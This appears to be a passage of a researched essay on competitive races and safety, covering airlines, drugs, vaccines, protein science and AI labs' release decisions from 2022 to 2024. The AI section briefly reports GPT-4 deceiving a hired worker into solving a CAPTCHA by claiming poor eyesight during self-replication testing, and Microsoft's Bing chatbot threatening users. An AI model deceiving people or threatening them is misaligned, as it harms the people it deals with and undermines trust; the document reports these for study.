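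Rose used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, a total of 726 airline-years. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating profit as a share of revenue in the previous year. She didn't use the same year's profit because the cost of a crash can lower it, which could have created a link between low profit and accidents even if low profit didn't make accidents more likely.

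Accidents are rare, so Rose used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events. The expected number of accidents is the number of departures *D* times an accident rate, and the rate depends on the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = *D* × exp(*b*₁ × profit margin + *b*₂ × average flight length + …)

The other terms cover the airline's experience, its share of international flights, operations in Alaska, and conditions that changed from year to year. A negative *b*₁ means more profitable airlines have fewer accidents.

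Rose estimated *b*₁ at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. An airline whose profit margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate in the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profits and safety.

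The effect was strongest among the smaller carriers, where one extra percentage point of profit was associated with roughly 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest carriers, although the estimates were too imprecise to prove that the groups differed. In reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, one extra point of profit was associated with 4 to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. The incident data are less reliable because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

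A struggling airline may be unable to borrow for maintenance, or may have little left to lose if a crash bankrupts it. Rose suggests that large airlines have fewer such problems, or that the FAA watches them more closely. Her results support the idea that spare money helps smaller airlines operate more safely, but give little reason to expect the largest to become safer as they grow richer. She also found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978 and airlines began to compete much harder on price.

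Another study from the period, by Evans, covered 105 carriers from 1970 to 1987 and produced almost the same estimate, with less precision. Later research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because airlines are most tempted to save a little on safety when the saving could decide whether they meet their goal. On this evidence, a modest improvement in profits could make an airline less careful if it brings the goal within reach.

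### Why flying became safe anyway

The general improvement in safety was much larger than any effect of profits. In one version of Rose's model, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year from 1957 to 1986, so each year brought about the same reduction as that associated with the extra 7.6 points of profit.

Much of the explanation is that the same rules apply to leaders and followers. A new airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. The FAA also certifies the people and practices involved in building, maintaining and operating aircraft, and sets the rules for flying them, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). A company that takes time to meet these standards doesn't have to worry that a rival will skip them.

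In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 from everyone, the runner-up can no longer overtake by cutting its safety below that level. The leader can then raise its own safety to 0.7, above the required minimum, and still finish level or just ahead.

Crashes are also expensive for those who cause them. Victims' families sue, insurers raise premiums, and regulators may ground the whole fleet. Insurers helped set British standards in the 1950s, when they held four of the 18 seats on the Air Registration Board. A manufacturer pays for much of the damage when its airliners crash, whereas in most AI race models a careless developer's disaster harms everyone.

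Crash investigators publish their findings, so every manufacturer can learn from one company's accident, as Boeing did from the Comet crashes. Since the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have also pooled data on near misses and minor faults through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. In the ten years to 2008, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83%, although newer aircraft and other rules contributed. The essay *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar organisation for AI companies. But the aviation industry had many accidents to learn from, and by the essay's count they have killed about 185,000 people. Learning about a catastrophic AI danger in this way would cause unacceptable harm.

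Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, found little sign of a race to the bottom in aviation's use of AI. Companies were slow to put machine learning into systems that could cause a crash, partly because existing certification methods require engineers to show in advance how a system will behave. These rules slowed the whole industry, including companies that might otherwise have moved first.

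This protection depends on the regulator's independence. Until 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Regulators also rely on manufacturers' own staff for much of the checking, because they can't inspect every part themselves. In 1955, the Comet court considered giving this work to independent inspectors but decided that the existing system was essentially satisfactory. In 2020, the House committee's staff found that some Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf had known of problems with the MAX and not told the agency. That December, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over these employees and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS.

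## Medicines and vaccines, 1980 to 2021

Drug makers, like aircraft makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires tests in animals and then trials in people. The first company to finish can earn billions of dollars, but it can lose as much if it has missed a danger.

### The first statin

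Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the body uses to make it. Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, isolated the first one, compactin, from a mould in 1973. By the summer of 1979, Sankyo was testing it in patients at twelve hospitals, ahead of everyone else.

The American company Merck came second. According to *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (Endo, 2010), Merck obtained samples of compactin and Sankyo's confidential data in 1976 under an agreement between the two companies. Merck's scientists then found a very similar molecule, lovastatin, in another mould. Endo, who had moved to a university, also discovered lovastatin. According to the biographical article *Akira Endo*, he found it about three months after Merck but applied for a patent four months earlier.

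| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1978 | Sankyo begins testing compactin in people |
| April 1980 | Merck begins testing lovastatin in people |
| August 1980 | Sankyo abandons compactin |
| September 1980 | Merck suspends its trials |
| July 1982 | Outside doctors start giving lovastatin to patients with very high cholesterol |
| 1984 | Merck begins large trials and long-term safety studies in dogs |
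| September 1987 | The FDA approves lovastatin, the first statin on the market |
| 1989 | Sankyo launches a different statin, pravastatin |

Sankyo gave no reason for stopping. Endo had left by then and reports only secondhand that some dogs had developed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Those dogs had received 100 or 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day for two years. Dogs on 20 milligrams showed nothing abnormal, and patients needed less than 1. Endo thinks Sankyo could have continued by capping the dose at 25 milligrams, as it later did with pravastatin.

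Merck knew much less. Roy Vagelos, then its head of research, recalls in *A conversation with P. Roy Vagelos* (Neill, 2014) hearing a rumour that compactin caused tumours in animals. He telephoned Sankyo, which told him the matter was "an industry secret". Lovastatin might do the same, so he stopped its trials at once.

Merck had been behind from the start and took the lead only when Sankyo dropped out. About a month later, Merck stopped without being ordered to, giving up a lot of time on the basis of little evidence.

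The sacrifice looked smaller in 1980 than it does now. *Statins*, a history by the FDA's historian (Junod 2007), describes a general pessimism about cholesterol drugs. One had caused cataracts, and in a large trial of another, clofibrate, more patients died on the drug than on a placebo. Nobody had yet proved that lowering cholesterol with a drug prevented heart disease, and a statin that caused cancer would have been worthless anyway. Vagelos may well have acted out of concern for patients, as he says, but a manager who cared only about money could have made the same decision.

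The FDA then helped to end the pause. It reviewed the animal data, including the findings on compactin, and allowed outside doctors to treat patients for whom other drugs had failed. Junod stresses that the FDA, not Merck, made this decision. In March 1984 Merck applied to run its own trials, two months after a large study of an older drug showed that lowering cholesterol reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19%. Merck therefore returned to the drug when the danger looked smaller and the market looked bigger. The dogs in Merck's own tests developed no tumours.

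Merck paused for 22 months, testing nothing in people, and still reached the market two years before Sankyo. That was partly luck, because compactin would probably have been first if Sankyo had capped the dose and carried on. But some people must have died in the 1980s for lack of a drug that turned out to be safe, since a later trial of Merck's second statin, in about 4,400 people, found 30% fewer deaths among those who took it.

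### Vioxx

Merck behaved very differently twenty years later. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. Several companies therefore developed drugs that block only COX-2. Celebrex reached American pharmacies first, in early 1999, and the FDA approved Merck's drug, Vioxx, that May.

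Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of these drugs, reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage. But according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. In groups of about 4,000, that is roughly 20 people against 4.

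The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, and Merck adopted this explanation. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, and VIGOR had no placebo group to show how many heart attacks would have happened without either drug, so the explanation was possible. But if Vioxx caused no heart attacks, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five, far more than aspirin does.

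A trial against a placebo could have settled the question. Outside scientists urged the FDA to demand more safety testing, but the agency asked only for label changes, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

The answer came from a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. This time, half of the 2,586 patients took a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. The trial's outside monitors recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

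Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily and went further than the monitors had asked, but it did so more than four years after the first clear warning. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, cites an estimate that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in the United States. It also describes a published report of a Vioxx trial that left out some of the patients' deaths. The report's lead author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx lawsuits.

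Merck suspended lovastatin on a rumour in 1980, but in 2000 it kept selling Vioxx despite the results of VIGOR, a trial of 8,000 people. Vagelos's retirement may be part of the reason. Merck also had more money at stake. Lovastatin had earned nothing when it was suspended, while Vioxx was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year by 2003 and had a rival that patients could switch to. There was also a harmless explanation available for the VIGOR results, whereas nobody at Merck had one for the rumoured findings in dogs in 1980.

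Bayer launched its statin, cerivastatin, in the United States in 1998, when five others were already on sale. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, internal documents recorded several cases of harm within three or four months in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. Bayer did not withdraw cerivastatin until 2001, after reports of fatal muscle damage.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

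A vaccine maker that held back for safety in 2020 had to weigh possible harm from its vaccine against the certain harm of more COVID-19 deaths during the delay. About a thousand Americans were dying of the disease each day in late October, and more than three thousand a day by January.

Russia held back least. On 11 August, President Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V, a vaccine that researchers had tested on 76 people. The large trial began the following month. Interim results published in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%, although outside scientists found inconsistencies in the data. The early approval brought Russia publicity but little trust, and in a Russian poll that month about six in ten people said they did not want the vaccine.

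The Western front-runner in the summer of 2020 was the vaccine from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford. On 6 September, its trials stopped worldwide because a British volunteer had developed symptoms of an inflamed spinal cord. British regulators let the trial there resume after six days, but the FDA did not let the American trial, which had barely started, resume until 23 October. By then Moderna had finished enrolling its 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer was close to having results. Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December 2020. The American trial's results came out in March 2021, and the United States never authorised the vaccine. The forced pause helped put AstraZeneca behind its rivals in the United States, though confusion over the doses in its other trials also hurt it.

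Moderna's delay was closer to a choice. Moderna and Pfizer, which was working with the German company BioNTech, both started their large trials on 27 July. In early September, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company was enrolling people more slowly to recruit more Black, Latino and other minority volunteers. COVID-19 was hitting these groups hardest, and a trial with few of them would have provided less evidence about how the vaccine worked for them. Government scientists, who were running the trial jointly with Moderna, had wanted this too, so the company was not entirely free to refuse.

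Moderna announced its results on 16 November, a week after Pfizer. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart and Pfizer's were three, which would account for the gap, so it doesn't show that the slower enrolment delayed Moderna.

On 8 September 2020, nine companies, including AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, pledged not to seek approval for a vaccine until a large trial had shown that it was safe and effective. President Donald Trump had been suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many Americans feared that politics would determine whether one was approved. The companies gave up very little by making the pledge, because none of them had finished a large trial and they all needed the public to trust the product. The pledge also gave each company some assurance that the other eight would not seek approval on weaker evidence.

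The FDA made that promise firmer on 6 October, over objections from the White House, by requiring that at least half of a company's volunteers be two months past their last dose before it could apply for emergency authorisation. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had talked of having an answer by the end of October, but on 16 October he wrote that the company could not apply before the third week of November.

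| Delay | Length | Chosen or forced |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna enrols more slowly | Probably days to a few weeks | Mostly chosen, with government encouragement |
| Nine companies pledge to wait for large trials | None that anyone can identify | Chosen |
| AstraZeneca's trials stop | 6 days in Britain, nearly 7 weeks in the United States | Forced |
| Johnson & Johnson's trial stops over an unexplained illness | 11 days | Forced |
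| The FDA requires two months of follow-up | 11 days for Pfizer, counting from its first results to its application | Forced |

Most of the delays were therefore forced, and the one that a company mainly chose for itself was short. These precautions did not prevent all harm. In March 2021, doctors in Europe linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to a dangerous clotting disorder too rare for a trial of 30,000 people to detect reliably.

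### Why waiting was cheap

Suppose one vaccine maker is ten days ahead of another and wants to watch its volunteers for thirty more days. If it waits alone, it finishes twenty days behind. If the regulator makes both companies wait, both finish thirty days later and the first is still ten days ahead.

Governments had also made it less important to be first. The United States ordered 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna that summer, and for months afterwards every maker could sell all it produced, so a company could lose a week without losing the customer. Merck did not have that security with Vioxx, because a patient who switched to Celebrex might never come back.

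Trials have a further safeguard, the data and safety monitoring board. In most large trials, neither the patients nor the company know who is getting the real drug. The board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, can find out. It usually works like this:

1. Before the trial starts, the company and the board agree when the board will look at the data and how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping.
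2. The board compares the two groups at those times, or sooner if somebody falls seriously ill.
3. It advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures.

A company that stops a trial on its own has to justify the decision to investors, and some of its managers will argue that the illness was a coincidence. A halt is closer to routine when an outside committee reviews the case under rules that everyone accepted beforehand. AstraZeneca's rivals worked under similar rules, so it could expect them to stop in the same circumstances, as Johnson & Johnson did in October. The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest for AI companies would serve a similar purpose.

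A board can also correct a company in public. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79% effective in the American trial. The board objected that the company might have used outdated data, and the government institute overseeing the trial published the objection overnight. On 25 March, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%.

Safety boards don't always stop a trial when they see signs of harm. In late 1999, VIGOR's board saw more heart trouble among the patients on Vioxx but let the trial run to its end. Stopping a trial can also be handled badly. In *ADAPT*, Nissen (2006) criticises an Alzheimer's prevention trial that ended early without rigorous procedures. The data collected by then could not support a reliable conclusion, so doctors learned less about the danger than they might have.

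### When the regulator is in a hurry

Approval rules protect a careful leader only if the regulator takes its time, and since 1992 the FDA has worked to deadlines. Drug companies pay it fees, and in return it promises to decide on nine out of ten applications on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs, such as those for illnesses with no good treatment. For other drugs, it fell from twelve months to ten in 1997.

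The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA makes decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still awaiting a decision. Under the six-month deadline, that rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

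Whether the hurry harmed patients is more controversial. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They first reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline, and 3% of the others, later needed a black box warning, the FDA's most serious, or left the market for safety reasons. The FDA found errors in the data, and the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Vioxx was approved just before a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

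Reviewers may take longer over drugs that worry them, so the drugs approved late may have been riskier to begin with. The 2012 study tried to adjust for this by accounting for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they regarded as errors in the data, added other possible causes and found no statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

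Other evidence is consistent with Carpenter's. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines the informal deadlines that officials set themselves. About a fifth of approvals come in a rush before the December holidays, and these drugs are associated with more harm to patients afterwards. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but the hurry very likely does some damage.

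### Racing without a regulator

No regulator decides when a scientist may publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this freedom to measure how competition affects the care scientists take. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. It also records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could see how long the team spent on it.

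Some proteins matter more than others. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts that were known before anyone started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this measure with those at the 10th:

- The more promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the object of a race between teams.
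- Teams finished them more than two months faster.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

If quality followed a bell curve, the last figure would mean that an otherwise average structure ranked below roughly three-quarters of the others.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell with importance simply because important proteins are harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the cause, quality should have fallen just as steeply with importance in these groups' work, but it fell less. In a separate experiment, the researchers told scientists from several fields that a hypothetical project faced either more or less competition. Those who expected strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer checks.

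The reward for this haste was limited, because teams that lost a race still kept most of the credit. Hill and Stein's companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to get into a top journal.

The study shows that scientists cut corners when they merely suspect that a rival is close behind. They usually couldn't see how far their rivals had got, so the study can't show what a team would do if it knew it was ahead. Other teams eventually restore most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Repeating the work usually takes a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

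## Frontier AI labs from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, AI companies did not need a regulator's approval to release a chatbot, so they decided for themselves when one was ready. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write computer code. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a model better than anything it had released, and all three kept these models private for some months.

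| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude |
| June 2022 | A Google engineer says publicly that the company's LaMDA chatbot is sentient, and Google suspends him |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside experts to test it |
| September 2022 | Two former LaMDA developers open their own chatbot service, Character.AI |
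| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, using an older model |
| December 2022 | Google managers declare a "code red" |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using an early version of GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic introduces Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens its Bard chatbot to people in the United States and Britain |

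### Claude and LaMDA

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished Claude. Some of them feared that a release would make other labs rush out their own chatbots with less testing, according to Singh's *Anthropic*, a 2026 history of the company in Open magazine. Amodei shared that fear and kept Claude for internal research. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had begun to deploy Claude because the best publicly available models were no longer so far behind.

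*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in Time, says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" in a podcast interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

These accounts come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success, which made the choice to hold back look like a much larger sacrifice. In the summer of 2022, nobody knew that a chatbot would attract a hundred million users, and even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a modest "research preview". Anthropic also had few staff and little computing power to serve the public. Still, it had a working product, nobody had ordered it to wait, and its stated reason fits what it did. Anthropic probably did hold back for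 safety, but it didn't know how much it was giving up.

In a later paper, researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, used the decision as an example of a costly signal, an action that makes a promise believable because the sender gives something up by taking it. One of the researchers, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper because it compared his company unfavourably with Anthropic, and the dispute became part of the boardroom conflict of November 2023.

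Google first showed its language model LaMDA publicly in May 2021. In June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed it was sentient, a company spokesman told the Washington Post that Google was taking a "restrained, careful approach" because of concerns about fairness and factual accuracy. That August, Google let small groups of people try LaMDA in a few limited demonstrations.

There were also commercial reasons to wait:

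- **Reputation.** Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers would hurt Google more than a small startup. Meta had just taken down a science chatbot, Galactica, after three days of ridicule.
- **Cost.** John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.
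- **Readiness.** Hennessy also said that Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was ready for a product.
- **Advertising.** Google earned most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that gave one direct answer would leave less room for them.

A company that cared only about protecting its search business would have acted much the same way. Google's restraint looks more like coasting on its lead than giving up some of that lead for safety, although concern about false answers was both a commercial and a safety reason to hold back. Because of its restraint, Google also lost Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped build LaMDA and wanted to release it. They left and started Character.AI.

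### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 is the clearest early case of a leading lab waiting to release a model. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. In its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that it spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, partly because it was concerned that racing could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. An earlier version gave the figure as eight months.

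More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous uses of GPT-4 in fields from chemistry to computer security. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money. It could not, although in one task it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often and built software to detect misuse.

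The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 without access to the final version, and it could not give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. It called its work so far "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*.

Some of the delay was ordinary product development. A model that has learned to predict text needs further training, in which people rate its answers, before it makes a good chatbot. That training made GPT-4 both safer and more useful. The released version scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous model on an internal test of avoiding made-up facts. OpenAI was also so short of computing power at the launch that it limited how many messages paying customers could send. Even a company with no interest in safety would have needed some of those seven months,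 but no published document shows how many.

OpenAI also hired forecasters, chosen for their record in prediction contests, and asked them how the timing, publicity and pricing of GPT-4 would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They predicted that several changes would reduce racing, including delaying the release by a further six months and launching the model more quietly than GPT-3.

On publicity, OpenAI answered that quiet launches had recently done little to prevent excitement about products with striking new abilities that anyone could try. It gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay. The document also gives no date for the forecast, so OpenAI may have waited somewhat longer because of it, but nothing in the document suggests that it waited a further six months. OpenAI publicized the launch by demonstrating GPT-4 in a live broadcast and announcing business customers on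 the same day.

OpenAI could probably have delayed GPT-4 without losing its lead. Its rivals took about a year to match the model. By Perrigo's account, Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first Claude to outperform GPT-4, and by some measures the best model then available. If OpenAI had waited until September 2023 to release GPT-4, and its rivals had progressed at the same speed, it would still have been about six months ahead. Those rivals might have progressed more slowly without GPT-4 to study and compete with. However, OpenAI could not know this in March 2023, and half a year without its best product would have lost it customers and investment.

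Eight days after GPT-4 launched, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training any stronger model for six months. No major lab agreed. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", but he did not present this as a pause, and the company continued to build on GPT-4.

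### ChatGPT and the reaction

While GPT-4 was still in testing, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already available to software developers, so OpenAI did not publish a comparable safety report. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had made the decision to launch in mid-November, about two weeks before the release. Some feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also expected that watching people use GPT-3.5 would help them improve GPT-4.

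OpenAI was holding back its best model while it rushed out a weaker one to avoid losing first place, and the weaker model had a much larger effect on the race.

Google's managers reassigned teams to AI products within weeks. According to the CSET researchers, the company created a "green lane" to move products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. On 6 February 2023, it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

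In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tested Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of the company's AI ethics group had overruled a finding that Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision and had limited the risk by releasing Bard as an experiment. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

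Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, moved even faster. When it launched the Bing chatbot, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions.

Microsoft had already released an early version of the chatbot in India without completing a safety review that its agreement with OpenAI required. Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board in many hours of briefings, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Because Bing used GPT-4, members of the public were talking to the model five weeks before OpenAI officially released it, which shortened OpenAI's delay.

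The companies that held back did little to delay the race. If Claude would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT had Anthropic released it in August 2022, then Anthropic's decision to wait postponed the race by about three months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's caution did not discourage OpenAI either, because OpenAI's executives could not count on Google staying cautious.

The weakness of this kind of restraint was that it was private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company slows down because it expects its rival to do the same, and each can see whether the other does. In 2022, Anthropic had not told OpenAI how long it would wait or asked for anything in return. OpenAI could see only that other labs had chatbots they might release any day. If OpenAI had heard rumours of Claude, Anthropic's unreleased model, they may have added to the pressure on it, though nobody has shown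 that this happened.

Anthropic did keep its commitment to itself, in that it released Claude only after others had released similar products. But this rule made its restraint depend on its rivals' behaviour, leaving it free to join a race once another lab had started one.

By March 2024, Anthropic was no longer waiting for others, and Claude 3 was at or near the top of the public rankings. Some early supporters had understood that the company would not push the frontier forward, while others thought it had promised only to stay close to the frontier. In 2023, Anthropic had written that it could not let "excessive caution" leave careful researchers working on outdated systems.

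### OpenAI's charter

Companies also made promises about what they would do later. In its charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would reach AGI within two years.

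The commitment in OpenAI's charter is stronger than a commitment to delay, because the company would leave the race. But it applies only if OpenAI is losing, so the charter does not require the company to slow down while it leads. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building artificial general intelligence.

The promise may have lost much of its force in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. According to The New Yorker, Amodei, then a senior researcher there, put protecting the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He says Altman denied the provision existed until he read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. Amodei left in 2020 and now runs OpenAI's main competitor,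 so he is not a neutral witness, but the account draws on his notes from the time.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In April 2026, it published a new set of principles that does not mention stepping aside for anyone, according to a news report reposted on index.vn.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, with GPT-4 well ahead of its competitors, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, later proposed that one way to use a lead was to move computing power from capabilities to alignment, as OpenAI had publicly promised to do.

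*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report in Fortune, found that the company did not give its safety team the promised share. Six people familiar with the team said its computing budget never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. The shortage prevented some of the team's more ambitious research. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

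The promise was also unclear. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023:

| Meaning of the promise | Chips for the team |
|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 throughout |
| 20% spread evenly over four years | 5,000 throughout |
| 20% spread unevenly | 1,000 or 2,000 for three years, and most of the rest in the fourth |

Nobody told the team which of these interpretations OpenAI meant. The New Yorker's sources later put the team's share at 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest chips. Under the last interpretation, so small a share would not have broken the promise in the first year. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, so the team could never receive the larger share due later. When Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, complained about the shortage, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him that the commitment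 had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for products that made money.

Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They preferred rigorous testing of models under development to theoretical work on future ones. In August, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This promise differed from the original, which was about one team's work, and outsiders could not check it.

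Internal politics made the shortage worse. Even in a company that is ahead, a safety budget is easy to cut when it depends on one executive's standing. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned five days later. Most of Kahn's sources said chips became harder to get after that, though one said it had been a problem from the start.

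### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Under a policy from the previous December, OpenAI had to test whether new models could contribute to catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. In July, the Washington Post reported that the team responsible had about a week to test GPT-4o, and that the company had sent out launch party invitations before the tests were finished. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said.

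OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its staff. An employee who worked on the tests said that they had met the requirements but the company was rethinking its approach. In August, OpenAI published the test results. It had rated the model no higher than "medium" risk in any category, and its policy allowed the release of models at that level.

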